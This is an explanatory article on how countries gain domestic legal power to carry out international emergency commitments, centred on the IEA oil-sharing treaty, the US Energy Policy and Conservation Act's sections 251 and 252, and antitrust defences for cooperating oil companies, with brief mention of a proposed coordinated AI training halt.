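# Domestic legal authority to carry out international emergency commitments

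## How an international promise becomes a power to act at home

Governments promise one another to act together in emergencies. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of oil-consuming states founded in 1974, have promised to help each other through oil shortages, and in March 2026 they agreed on their largest joint release of oil stocks so far. Almost every country has accepted the International Health Regulations (IHR), the World Health Organization's binding rules on disease emergencies. Some proposals call for a training halt, in which governments would jointly order a stop to the computing runs that create the most capable AI models. To keep such a promise, a government usually has to make private companies do something or stop doing something, and it can do that only if its national law gives it the power.

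Suppose an energy minister agrees at a meeting in Paris that oil companies in her country will sell part of their reserves, starting the next day. In many countries, the agreement alone would not oblige a refinery to sell, because the parties to it are states. If the refinery kept its oil, the country would breach its commitment to other countries, but the refinery would break no law, and officials who seized the oil would be acting unlawfully. The country therefore needs implementing legislation, meaning national law that gives the government the powers it needs to keep the commitment. The powers this legislation must add vary by country.

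### What a treaty does inside a country

In the United Kingdom, the gap between making an international promise and having the power to carry it out at home is deliberate. Ministers can make treaties without an Act of Parliament under the royal prerogative, the remainder of the Crown's old powers, but they cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law. In the 2017 Miller case, which concerned whether ministers could begin Britain's exit from the EU without a statute, the UK Supreme Court explained that if a treaty could alter people's rights and duties at home, ministers could legislate by signing one. A treaty therefore binds the country internationally but changes nobody's legal position at home until Parliament incorporates it by statute. Lawyers call this dualism, and in the court's words it "exists to protect Parliament not ministers". Ministers cannot avoid the rule by making regulations,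 because they can generally make them only where a statute grants the power. The court restated the rule in 2021, in a judgment that *Reasserting/Reappraising Dualism* (Masterman, 2021) called an "unyielding defence" of it.

The prerogative does affect private people directly in at least two ways, though neither would help the minister with her refinery. The Crown may destroy property in wartime to defend the country, although the common law required it to pay compensation. The Crown can also change the facts to which an existing law applies. When it extended British territorial waters, for example, broadcasting from ships in the added strip of sea became a crime.

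Dutch law, by contrast, gives some treaty provisions direct effect, meaning that they work as law inside the country without a statute. Under Article 93 of the constitution, provisions of treaties and of resolutions by international institutions that "may be binding on all persons by virtue of their contents" become binding once the state has published them (English text in NUS Centre for International Law, *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice*, 2012). Under Article 94, these provisions override Dutch statutes that conflict with them.

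It is hard to know in advance which treaty clauses a court will apply directly. The Netherlands banned smoking in bars and restaurants in July 2008, and three years later it exempted cafés of under 70 square metres with no staff. Campaigners sued, relying on a clause about smoke in indoor public places in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The Dutch Supreme Court found the clause precise enough to apply directly, according to a summary by Tobacco Control Laws, a database of tobacco legislation and litigation. The exemption, by then more than three years old, lost its force on the day of the ruling, 10 October 2014, as the junior health minister van Rijn (2014) told the Senate in *Verduidelijking van de rookverboden in de Tabakswet*.

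Courts still disagreed about the same clause after that ruling. When the campaigners later challenged smoking rooms in cafés, a district court held that the clause had no direct effect and an appeal court held that it had, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Non-Smokers Association CAN v. Netherlands* (2018) recounts. The Supreme Court sided with the campaigners in September 2019. Its ruling banned the rooms at once and upset a deal between the government and the hospitality trade to close them in 2022. Van Rijn's successor Blokhuis (2019), in *Tabaksbeleid*, told parliament that inspectors could not start enforcing the ban immediately and would not do so for the time being. In 2015, a court in The Hague had decided that another clause of the treaty, on protecting health policy from the tobacco industry's interests, has no direct effect, as the University of Groningen's *Court decision concerning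 close ties between Dutch government and tobacco industry* reported.

In both cases that the campaigners won, Dutch law already contained a smoking ban, and the treaty only removed an exception to it. A treaty clause is harder to put into effect where no national ban exists, because someone still has to define the offence and set the penalty. For example, EU sanctions regulations apply directly in the Netherlands and need no national law to give them content. The foreign minister still issues a Dutch regulation prohibiting violations so that offenders can be prosecuted, as the Dutch central bank (DNB) explains in *Structure of sanctions legislation*.

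The United States combines elements of both systems. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts directly enforce only self-executing provisions, which become domestic law on ratification. For other provisions, Congress must generally pass a statute before a court can enforce them. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, the Supreme Court has treated a provision as non-self-executing where its text shows that it was not meant to be self-executing, or where the Senate consented to the treaty on that condition.

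Emergency commitments are likely to need an implementing statute. Lower courts have said or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, create criminal liability or raise revenue, because those powers belong to Congress, though the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point. If Congress does nothing, existing law continues to apply at home and the country may be in default abroad. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued in 1796 over whether Congress has a duty to legislate in that situation, and no court has ever decided the question. Many American commitments are not treaties in this sense. The President often makes executive agreements, which bind the country without a Senate vote, and non-binding instruments, such as joint summit statements, which as Mulligan notes do not change existing legal authority.

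A treaty can, however, widen Congress's power to legislate. Before 1916, two federal courts had held that statutes protecting migratory birds intruded on the powers of the states. The United States then concluded a treaty on the birds, and in 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that implemented it. Courts may still read such statutes narrowly. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused to apply the act implementing the chemical weapons treaty to a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, finding that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover such local crimes. A legislature that wants an implementing law to reach far into private conduct should say so clearly in the text.

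### Before the crisis or during it

A government can get the power it lacks from a statute enacted in advance, from a general emergency law, or from a new act that the legislature passes during the crisis.

A statute enacted in advance creates a standby authority, a power that cannot be used until a stated condition is met. The event or decision that makes it usable is the trigger. Often the law also requires a finding, a formal determination by an official that the condition is met. The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 (EPCA), for example, defines a "severe energy supply interruption" as a shortage that the President determines to have certain features, according to the text on the US government's GovInfo site. The finding fixes a date and makes one person answerable for the decision.

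The legislature then finishes its slow work before the emergency begins. Under the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977, for example, a ministerial order is enough when the rules carry out a treaty or a binding decision of an international organisation, according to DNB. The legislature can debate the power at leisure and attach limits to it. In Britain, at least, ministers cannot use the prerogative to escape limits that Parliament has set by statute, a principle that the UK Supreme Court traced to a 1920 case about the wartime taking of property. But the legislature has to anticipate an emergency that has not happened yet, and the government does not need its approval again when the emergency comes.

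A general emergency law can cover dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations within hours on almost any subject, including the requisition of property. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. They lapse after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison, a penalty that may not deter a large company.

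The act can be used only if an event or situation threatens serious damage in the United Kingdom to human welfare, the environment or security. This is a problem for a promise of mutual help, which may fall due when no such threat exists. The minister in Paris may have agreed to sell because other countries are short, even though her own country's tanks are full. A refinery could then argue with some force that her country has no emergency.

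The remaining option is to pass a new act when the emergency arises, which can be very fast. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British government recalled Parliament to stop the Chinese owners of British Steel from closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Ghazi reports in *Anything but Ironclad* that the government published the bill less than two hours before the debates began, and that the Commons spent under three hours on it and the Lords under four. It became law that day as the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act. The act lets ministers direct a steel company to keep its plant in use, or themselves do anything the company could do for that purpose. Disobeying a direction is a crime, and Parliament does not vote on the directions.

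Parliament gave up control over how long the powers would last. The business secretary told MPs that he did not want them a minute longer than necessary. Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry* reproduces the debate in which a peer quoted this and asked where the sunset clause was (a clause that ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it). Peers had drafted amendments to add one, but they didn't vote on any of them after the minister in the Lords promised regular updates. Fourteen months later, in June 2026, the Commons was still considering whether to repeal the act as part of a nationalisation bill, which Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* summarises.

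Parliament has legislated for an international agreement with the same haste. In a single day, 30 December 2020, both Houses passed the bill implementing Britain's trade agreement with the EU. Baroness Taylor, chair of the House of Lords Constitution Committee, complained that the committee had received the bill less than 24 hours before it reached the House and could not make its normal assessment (UK Parliament, *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU future relationship bill*). The same committee had argued in 2009 that Parliament should fast-track legislation only in exceptional circumstances (UK Parliament, *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals*, 2009).

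Passing an act in one day also requires a government that can command a majority that day. The steel act concerned one country and, in practice, one plant. If twenty governments have promised to act together and each must first pass a law, they cannot do so until the slowest legislature has passed its own, and any legislature may refuse.

### Fixed and moving references

The drafters of a standby law have to decide how to tie it to an international commitment that may change after the law is passed. A fixed reference points to an international text as it stood on a given date, as in this invented clause: "The Minister may order companies to sell oil in order to carry out the Oil Emergency Agreement as signed on 1 March 2020." A second invented clause uses a moving reference, which follows the text, or an international body's decisions, as they change: "The Minister may order companies to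 sell oil in order to carry out the Oil Emergency Agreement as amended from time to time, and any decision of its Council."

When a law refers to a fixed version of an international agreement, the legislature knows exactly what it has approved, but each later change to the agreement may require another national law. International maritime conventions, for example, change regularly, and the British government used to bring each change into UK law through a mixture of acts and regulations. According to the official notes to *Section 106*, which amended the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, this caused delays, and inspectors in foreign ports sometimes challenged British ships as a result. The amendment lets ministers write regulations that refer to an international instrument as modified from time to time, so that later changes take effect in UK law automatically.

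The objection to a moving reference is that the legislature consents to rules that have not yet been written and that foreign governments will help write. Litigants have raised versions of this objection in court. A statute can also take a position between a fixed and a moving reference. EPCA, for example, defines the oil agreement as the one the United States signed on 18 November 1974, but the definition also covers amendments that add a member country or make technical or clerical corrections, though not substantive changes.

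### Six questions about any such law

Whether a law will work when a government needs it depends on details that are seldom clear from its title. A reader can find most of them by asking six questions.

1. What triggers it? A law that requires a shortage at home is of little use to a government that has promised to help others through theirs. A law triggered by an international decision avoids that problem, at some cost in national control.
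2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred? It may be a president, a minister or a regulator, and it matters whether a court can overturn the finding.
3. Whom does it bind? The steel act would not have let ministers give orders to a refinery, however urgent the need for oil.
4. What can the government order, and what happens to a company that refuses? Power to demand information is much weaker than power to make a company sell its stock or shut a plant.
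5. How does the law protect those who comply? A refinery that sells its reserves on the minister's orders may have to break a contract with a customer, and its lawyer will want to know who pays.
6. When does the power end, and who reviews it before then? An early sunset date guards against abuse, but the power may run out shortly before the emergency for which the legislature created it.

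## 1974 to 1982: the oil agreement and the American law written to carry it out

On 18 November 1974, in response to the oil embargo of the previous winter, sixteen oil-consuming countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program (the IEP Agreement), the treaty behind the IEA's emergency system. The amended text, *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), requires each member to pass any laws it needs to carry out the treaty and the decisions of the IEA's Governing Board, where every member government sits. In the meantime, the signatories applied the treaty provisionally, as far as their existing legislation allowed.

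The United States first joined the oil agreement provisionally, through an executive agreement made by the President. Congress's *Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (EPCA) became law on 22 December 1975. Eighteen days later the United States gave notice that it had obtained the necessary legislation and consented to be bound, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Authorities Available to the President to Respond to a Severe Energy Supply Interruption* (1982). The first purpose listed in section 2 of EPCA is to give the President "specific standby authority", subject to congressional review, to ration fuel, reduce demand and fulfil American obligations under the agreement.

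### What the members promised

The IEP Agreement contains four main obligations. Each member must hold emergency reserves, which the treaty set at 60 days of net oil imports at first and later at 90. Each must also keep a programme ready for cutting its oil consumption, be able to send oil to other members in a shortage, and give the IEA information about the oil market, including data on companies' stocks, costs and prices.

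Oil sharing begins when the members as a group lose, or can expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 percent of their normal consumption. Every member must then cut its own consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the loss reaches 12 percent. Each country's "supply right" is its reduced consumption minus the amount it must draw from its reserves. A country with less oil than its supply right receives the difference from the others, and a country with more must give up the excess.

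Suppose the group has only two members, each of which normally uses 100 barrels a day. Country A imports all its oil, while Country B produces 50 barrels and imports 50. An embargo on Country A cuts its imports by 20 barrels, so the group loses 10 percent of its supply. Both countries cut consumption to 93 barrels, or 186 in total. Only 180 are available, so the other 6 must come from reserves. Country A imports twice as much as Country B and therefore has twice the reserve obligation, so it draws 4 barrels and Country B draws 2. Subtracting these draws from 93 gives Country A a supply right of 89 barrels and Country B a supply right of 91. Country A has 80 barrels and is entitled to 9 more, which Country B must supply.

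Nobody has embargoed Country B, and its 9 barrels probably belong to oil companies that have already promised them to customers. Its government needs a law that lets it redirect those barrels.

The treaty also covers a shortage in a single country. If a shortage cuts one member's consumption by more than 7 percent, that member bears the first 7 percent and the others make up the rest by any means they choose.

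The decision to share oil is close to automatic. The IEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, find that the shortage has reached the required level. A committee of member governments and then the Governing Board review that finding within eight days. Unless the Board votes by a special majority to stop or limit the measures, members must implement them within 15 days.

### The American provisions

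Congress wrote at least one part of EPCA for each obligation.

| Treaty obligation | EPCA sections | What they let the government do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 151 to 161 | Build and use the Strategic Petroleum Reserve; make companies hold extra stocks |
| Demand restraint | 201 to 203 | Restrict energy use and ration motor fuel |
| Oil sharing | 251 and 252 | Order companies to supply other members; protect companies from antitrust law when they cooperate |
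| Information | 254 | Send industry data to the IEA |

The reserve obligation needed the least compulsion. In 1982 the Energy Department told the Justice Department that the stocks American companies already held were enough to meet it. EPCA also allowed the government to require importers and refiners to store up to 3 percent of the oil they had imported or refined in the previous year, but no statute obliged the government to use this power.

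Section 254 balances the treaty's reporting requirements against commercial secrecy. The Secretary of State may send the IEA the industry data that the agreement requires, but the government must normally combine trade secrets and financial information so that nobody can identify the company. It may send data on oil sharing without this protection during an international supply emergency, or if the President certifies that the IEA has adequate security. The second exception lapses if the President finds that other members are not supplying their own data. The President can withhold anything that would harm competition or national security. The full text is in the U.S. Code's *International oil allocations*.

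### How section 251 works

Section 251 contains the power that Country B would need. It lets the President make a rule directing anyone who produces, transports, refines, distributes or stores oil to do what the treaty's sharing provisions require. The rule can set quantities and prices. It can cover any oil that a company under American jurisdiction owns or controls, including a cargo travelling between two foreign countries. It also overrides certain restrictions on exporting American oil.

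The procedure, including two conditions that Congress added in 1982, has these steps:

1. The treaty's oil sharing system comes into operation.
2. The President determines that the treaty requires oil sharing. This starts an "international energy supply emergency", which lasts at most 90 days. The President can start another 90-day period by making the determination again, and must publish each determination in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
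3. The President sends Congress the rule for oil companies.
4. The President makes a finding that the rule is required to fulfil American obligations under the agreement, and sends it to Congress with a statement of when and how the rule will apply.
5. The rule takes effect. It must end within 12 months of the date on which the President sent it to Congress.

Congress receives the rule but does not vote on it, and section 251 sets no waiting period. However, because of the 12-month limit, a rule sent early has less time left to operate when a crisis comes. If a President sent Congress a rule in January to prepare for a crisis, and the crisis came in November, the rule could operate for only about two months before he had to send a new one.

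Under the section, the President "may" make a rule, so he could decline to make one even when the treaty required oil sharing. If he made one, the Justice Department expected courts to defer substantially to his judgment of what the treaty required and which measures were necessary.

The department's lawyers also thought the President could require a limited redistribution of oil within the United States, so that a company that gave up oil would share the loss with competitors that had kept theirs. They reasoned that companies might otherwise refuse to cooperate voluntarily. But they doubted that section 251 would support general price and allocation controls across the country.

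### Why Congress restricted it in 1982

As enacted in 1975, section 251 required the President to find that the treaty obliged the United States to share oil, but it did not require the treaty's sharing system to be in operation. This omission mattered because Article 22 of the treaty lets the Governing Board, by unanimous vote, activate "any appropriate emergency measures not provided for in this Agreement". Some people argued that the Board could use Article 22 to order oil sharing in a shortage of less than 7 percent, and that American emergency provisions would then apply.

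In December 1981 the Governing Board adopted a decision on smaller disruptions, noting that shortages below 7 percent had recently caused sharp price rises. The general American controls on oil prices and allocation had expired in September 1981. If section 251 had applied to such shortages, a President could have used it to reintroduce some of those controls through an international decision.

Congress closed this route in the Energy Emergency Preparedness Act of 1982. Senator James McClure, who proposed the change, said it would prevent misreadings by future administrations, other IEA countries and the IEA itself. The powers would apply only in a crisis, which he defined as a shortfall of at least 7 percent. The restriction still appears in a 2026 government copy of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

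The wording is less clear than McClure's explanation. It does not mention 7 percent, and requires only that oil sharing "has been activated pursuant to chapter IV" of the agreement. Article 22 is in chapter IV, so a lawyer could argue that a unanimous Board decision would still be enough. The Justice Department treated McClure's statement as settling the matter. It also reasoned from the text that Article 22 covers only measures the agreement does not already provide for, and that the agreement already provides for oil sharing.

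Section 251(c) also bars officials from using any other power to make companies send oil abroad to meet obligations under the IEP Agreement. The Justice Department noted that a President who independently concluded that an oil shortage threatened American security or the economy might still be able to order similar transfers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on property in which foreigners have an interest. He could not do so solely to carry out a Board decision.

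### Two clauses that kept the treaty at a distance

Section 3(7) of EPCA contains a fixed reference to the 1974 agreement. The Justice Department concluded from this reference that the President could not use EPCA to carry out any later substantive amendment to the agreement.

The treaty's amendment procedure gives Congress a reason for this caution. The Governing Board can amend the agreement by unanimous vote, and the executive branch casts the American vote. If EPCA had automatically incorporated every amendment, the President's representative could have helped to enlarge the President's powers over American companies by voting for an amendment. The treaty requires the Board to allow time for national constitutional procedures, but the executive might have argued that EPCA had already satisfied them.

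New Zealand made the opposite choice a year later in its *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, which defines the agreement as the 1974 text "and any amendment" and so covers later changes. When the country's treaty obligations require emergency measures, the Governor-General can proclaim a petroleum emergency and make regulations to restrain demand or supply petroleum to other members. These regulations override conflicting statutes and can protect a company that breaks a contract to comply with them.

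In EPCA, Congress gave the government powers to carry out the agreement without accepting responsibility for its terms. Section 255 bars reading the act as "advice and consent, ratification, endorsement, or other form of congressional approval" of the agreement's specific terms. "Advice and consent" is the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's role in making treaties, which the Senate had not exercised for this agreement. The President had made it.

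The executive relied on EPCA when it told other governments that the United States had completed its constitutional procedures, even though section 255 of the act disclaimed any approval of what the United States had agreed to. Section 255 did not weaken the specific powers in the act, but it made it harder to argue that Congress had also adopted the rest of the agreement, including obligations it had provided no power to carry out.

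### Demand plans and the legislative veto

Congress kept much more control over powers that would affect ordinary Americans. Section 201 gave the President 180 days to submit energy-saving plans and a plan for rationing petrol and diesel. An energy-saving plan could restrict public or private energy use but could not include rationing, taxes, fees or price controls. The President had to explain the likely effects on employment, regional economies and consumer prices.

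A plan could normally take effect only after each house of Congress had approved it by resolution. The President then had to find that either a severe energy supply interruption or the treaty required it. No plan could stay in effect for more than nine months. To start rationing, the President also had to send Congress a request, which either house could block by voting against it unless both had already approved it.

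These votes were forms of legislative veto, in which Congress gives the executive a power but can still approve or block its use without passing a new law. Legislative vetoes were attractive for standby powers because Congress could delegate broadly in advance and still decide whether to allow their use once an emergency came, and because the President could not veto its objection.

The Justice Department argued in its 1982 memorandum that the arrangement was unconstitutional for that reason. The American constitution requires an act with the force of law to pass both houses and then go to the President for signature or veto. A vote by one house met neither requirement, and a resolution passed by both houses still bypassed the President. The department also objected that such votes gave Congress a direct part in executing the law, which is the executive's job. It raised the same objection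 to a provision that let both houses end a declared national emergency by resolution.

The Supreme Court reached the issue in June 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives voted on its own to reverse that decision. The court held that the vote was a legislative act and therefore invalid without passage by both houses and presentation to the President. Two weeks later it affirmed a ruling against a veto that required both houses to act.

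After those decisions, the approval procedure in section 201 had no secure legal basis, and it was unclear whether the President's power would survive without it. In *Chadha* the court removed the House's veto but left intact the executive's power to suspend deportations. If a court had treated section 201 the same way, the President could have imposed energy restrictions that Congress had never approved. A court could instead have concluded that Congress would not have granted the power without the vote, and struck down both. Section 251 did not have this problem, because it required the President only to inform Congress.

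Congress can still reserve a decision for itself by constitutional means. For certain oil company plans approved after July 1985, for example, EPCA provides for a joint resolution of disapproval, which goes to the President as a bill does. This check is weaker because the President can veto the resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto.

Congress repealed sections 201 to 203 in 2000. According to the IEA's *United States' legislation on oil security*, EPCA now provides no national measures for restraining demand, although individual states have their own powers. The treaty still obliges the United States to have a demand-restraint programme ready.

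### An inventory of emergency powers

The 1982 act that restricted section 251 also required the Attorney General to describe the President's existing powers to respond to an oil shortage. The Justice Department completed the required memorandum on 15 November 1982, when there was no emergency. The department reviewed each relevant statute, compared the powers with the tasks the government might face, and grouped the powers by the kind of event that would make them usable.

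The department listed seven statutes for war, international tension and declared emergencies, and fifteen for less severe events, with some statutes in both groups. Only sections 251 and 252 of EPCA expressly required the treaty's sharing system to be in operation. For most other measures, the President would have to show something else, such as a threat to national defence or a shortage at home.

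The exercise also revealed gaps in the law. No statute authorised subsidies or tax credits to encourage companies to build up oil stocks. American companies that voluntarily helped to plan oil sharing within NATO had no special protection from antitrust law. The statutes were also inconsistent, with EPCA defining a "severe energy supply interruption" more narrowly than a 1979 energy conservation act did.

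The lawyers warned that their list was neither exhaustive nor decisive, because most of the powers depended on facts they could not know in advance. Even when such a list correctly identifies a power and the finding required to use it, a court may still reject that finding in a particular emergency.

The most difficult part of the memorandum concerned Governing Board decisions made when a shortage was below 7 percent. The Board's decision of December 1981 required members to consult in such cases and listed measures they might consider, such as lowering consumption or changing stocks. The United States voted for the decision but stated that it did not commit members to specific action. The Justice Department agreed and concluded that the decision raised no question about the President's powers until the Board went further.

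The President's options after a later Board decision would depend on what the Board asked for. He needed no emergency statute to appeal to the public to save fuel, but he could not order companies to share oil, because section 251 did not apply and its exclusivity clause ruled out using other statutes to do so.

Compulsory measures other than oil sharing, such as releasing government stocks, fell between these cases. EPCA allowed some of them when they were necessary to meet American "obligations" under the agreement. The lawyers thought a unanimous decision by the Governing Board might create such an obligation, since the 1974 treaty already required members to implement the Board's decisions, but they acknowledged that this was debatable. If they were right, the Board could create new obligations even though section 3(7) had fixed the treaty's text, and an American vote on the Board could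 help activate a power that Congress had granted years before.

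## 1975 to 1998: protecting oil companies from antitrust law when they cooperate

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Energy Policy and Conservation Act Amendments* (1997) describes the President's power to order oil sharing under section 251 as a last resort if voluntary sharing failed. The IEA's oil-sharing system relied first on the oil companies, which owned the cargoes and knew where they were. But such cooperation between competitors can be a crime under American antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies. Section 252 of EPCA therefore gives oil companies a defence in court if they cooperate through a government-supervised procedure.

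### How sharing oil can resemble a cartel

Suppose an embargo leaves Italy short of crude oil. One American company has a tanker bound for Japan that could go to Italy instead, a second company could supply the Japanese customer, and a third has empty storage tanks near Genoa. To arrange the switch, the three have to tell each other what oil they hold, where it is going and which customers each will serve.

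The companies' agreement with the government, reprinted in the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998), allows all of this. In an emergency, participants may also use tankers, terminals and pipelines regardless of who owns them, exchange refinery capacity, and raise or lower production.

Such arrangements would normally be legally risky for the companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime for competitors to agree to restrain trade, and dividing up customers is one of the clearest examples. Anyone whose business the agreement harmed can also sue for three times the loss. Good motives don't excuse such an agreement, and an official's approval may not either. In 1940 the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. It said that government employees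 could not have given the companies immunity by tacitly approving the scheme. AI developers that agreed to pause training together could face a similar risk.

### The supervised procedure

The current text of section 252, published in the U.S. Code as *International voluntary agreements*, provides for two kinds of documents. A voluntary agreement sets the general framework for companies to take part in the IEA's emergency work. A plan of action describes the types of steps they may take, and must be as specific as is reasonable given what is known when the government approves it.

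The Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, takes part in drafting these documents from the beginning. So does the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency that also enforces competition law. Either can propose an alternative that would do less harm to competition. Companies cannot carry out an agreement or plan until the Attorney General has consulted the FTC and approved it. The FTC must publish its views. Both agencies must normally receive the text 20 days before anyone uses it, although the government can shorten this period during an international energy supply emergency. The Attorney General can revoke an approval at any time, but revocation removes protection only for later conduct.

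Section 252 regulates meetings closely because they give competitors an opportunity to collude. Normally, a federal employee must call and chair each meeting, and consumers, other oil companies and the public may attend and present arguments. The IEA's own committees are exempt from these requirements, and the President can close certain other meetings to protect American foreign policy. A full-time federal employee must still be present at any exempt or closed meeting.

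The law requires a full record of every meeting, with a verbatim transcript where feasible. It also requires a record of anything participants say to each other about the agreement outside meetings. The Attorney General and the FTC can read these records, and members of the public can request them, though the government can withhold classified information and trade secrets.

### What a company has to prove

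To use the defence, a company that faces prosecution or a private suit must prove that it acted to develop or carry out an agreement or plan under section 252, and that it complied with the section and the government's rules. If it was carrying out an agreement or plan, it must also prove that its action was "specified in, or within the reasonable contemplation of" a document the government had approved. The defence fails if the prosecutor or plaintiff proves that the company acted for the purpose of injuring competition, which is the only issue in the defence on which they bear the burden of proof.

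Even companies that follow the procedure cannot use the defence for international oil sharing unless the President has determined that the IEP Agreement requires such sharing. The defence also does not cover agreements to allocate or price oil within the United States, even to ease shortages caused by sending oil abroad. According to the Justice Department, Congress left these agreements out at the request of the Ford administration and of the chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee.

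Because of the domestic exclusion, a company that gave up oil to help Italy could not safely agree with its American competitors to split the loss. After a 1983 test of the sharing system, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, noted that these companies needed a "fair sharing" programme among themselves.

Section 252 also gives companies a defence against claims for breach of contract. It applies when the main cause of the breach was something the company did during an international energy supply emergency to carry out an approved agreement or plan.

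### Why companies would have preferred immunity

Congress had once offered companies much stronger protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for mobilising industry for national defence, exempted conduct from the antitrust laws entirely if the President requested it under an approved voluntary agreement and found it to be in the public interest. Oil companies worked under such agreements from 1951. The government activated one after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, and again during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

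Congress reduced this immunity to a defence in 1975, when it enacted section 252. If a company has immunity, its conduct is not an antitrust violation, and it can ask a court to dismiss a case early. A company with only a defence may have to hand over documents and go to trial before it learns whether it is protected. If the court decides that one diverted cargo was outside the plan, the company could owe treble damages on that cargo. The company must also show that it followed the rules, so a procedural mistake could be expensive.

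The voluntary agreement is meant to reduce this risk. It provides that companies keep their defence even if an official or the IEA fails to do something the agreement requires. If the government later disapproves a company's action, the company keeps the defence for what it did before receiving notice.

Lawmakers did not always distinguish between immunity and a defence. Section 252 itself refers to "immunity" in several places, and the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 96-30* (1979) describes the protection as an "antitrust exemption". But the subsection on what a company can rely on in court grants only a defence.

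### Disputes over the voluntary agreement

In 1975 the President asked several oil companies to join a voluntary agreement under section 708 on the IEA's work. EPCA ended that agreement in March 1976, and companies joined a replacement under section 252. They could use the new agreement when the IEA tested its oil-sharing system in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976. The test included a proposed emergency organisation in which an industry group would work with IEA staff. GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program* (1977) examined how the American government had monitored the companies. By 1982 twenty American companies belonged to the agreement.

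Congress was reluctant to make the defence permanent. Between June 1979 and March 1984 it extended the defence ten times, sometimes by only a month. A longer extension in November 1979, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-133* (1979), also gave congressional committees access to meeting transcripts within 14 days. The act ordered the Secretary of Energy to report on whether more meetings should be open, how officials decided which transcripts to withhold, and how many people they assigned to supervision. These questions suggest that some members of Congress thought the companies' meetings were too secretive and had too little oversight.

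GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* reported that the oil companies said they would not join the sharing system voluntarily if Congress let the antitrust and contract defences expire in June 1985. They had an interest in saying so, and nobody could test the claim because no shortage had triggered the system. GAO still accepted that effective American participation largely depended on extending the authorities, and recommended that Congress do so.

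In July 1985 Congress removed the section's own expiry date but added a restriction on what the IEA's emergency manual called Type 1 activities. According to GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988), in these activities companies respond to a crisis by rearranging their delivery schedules as they choose, while in Type 2 transactions they work with the IEA. For any plan approved after 2 July 1985, the defences covered Type 1 activities only if the government had first sent the plan to Congress and Congress had not enacted a resolution of disapproval during a review period of up to 90 days.

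Type 1 activities were probably the quickest way to move oil, since companies did not have to wait for the IEA, but they were the hardest to supervise. An early draft plan by the Justice and Energy departments would have protected some of these activities from antitrust law. The departments then struggled to ensure that companies would report enough for the agencies to monitor competition. Some countries had also passed "blocking statutes" that prohibited companies from giving American officials information about their foreign affiliates.

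The IEA approved an alternative that would allow certain Type 2 transactions at any time during a crisis and give antitrust protection only to Type 2 transactions. The companies would have to try to persuade foreign governments to lift their blocking statutes. Both departments approved this plan, but it could not operate until the President found that an international energy supply emergency existed. In 1988 the Attorney General added a second plan of action to the voluntary agreement.

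### The gap that Congress closed in 1998

While American officials were settling how companies could share oil, the IEA was coming to prefer another emergency measure, coordinated drawdown, in which member governments release oil from their stocks at the same time. Its Governing Board adopted a decision on the measure in July 1984, at the urging of the United States. Governments could use it in a disruption too small to trigger oil sharing.

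Section 252 gave no antitrust defence to companies that helped to plan a stock release under the Board's 1984 decision. The defence applied only to the "allocation and information provisions" of the IEP Agreement, which dealt with oil sharing and market data. Congress had made this limit explicit in 1982 by confining the section to three chapters of the agreement. The Board's decision supplemented the sharing system in those chapters but was not part of them.

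The omission had a practical effect during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. The IEA prepared a plan to make 2.5 million barrels of oil a day available to the market, but it could not ask American companies specifically for their views on preparing the plan because of section 252's limits, as the Department of Energy later acknowledged. Governments managed to release the oil without this advice, though the companies would have known a good deal about where the oil could be refined and shipped.

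In 1995 the IEA's Governing Board decided that members should consider a coordinated stock release before oil sharing. At the time, American companies had an antitrust defence for cooperating in oil sharing, which the IEA hoped never to use, but not for cooperating in a stock release.

The Senate energy committee voted 20 to 0 in May 1997 for a bill that would close the gap. In September, the House of Representatives took up a different bill that would only have extended the existing authorities for a year. The White House's *H.R. 2472* (1997) supported the extension but warned that, without wider protection, companies could not help the IEA plan and carry out a stock release. The U.S. Congress added the wider protection to the House bill, which became law on 1 June 1998 as *Public Law 105-177* (1998).

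The amendment replaced the old phrase with "international emergency response provisions". The new term still covers the oil-sharing and information rules. It also covers emergency measures that the Governing Board adopts for the coordinated release of stocks that governments hold or control, and for "complementary actions" by governments during an actual or impending disruption.

The definition mentions the 1984 decision but does not restrict the defence to it, so the definition can be read to include later Board decisions on stock releases. EPCA's definition of the IEP Agreement, by contrast, remains tied to the 1974 text. Including later decisions is easier to justify here than it would be in section 251, because a new Board decision could widen the companies' protection but could not give the President more power over them.

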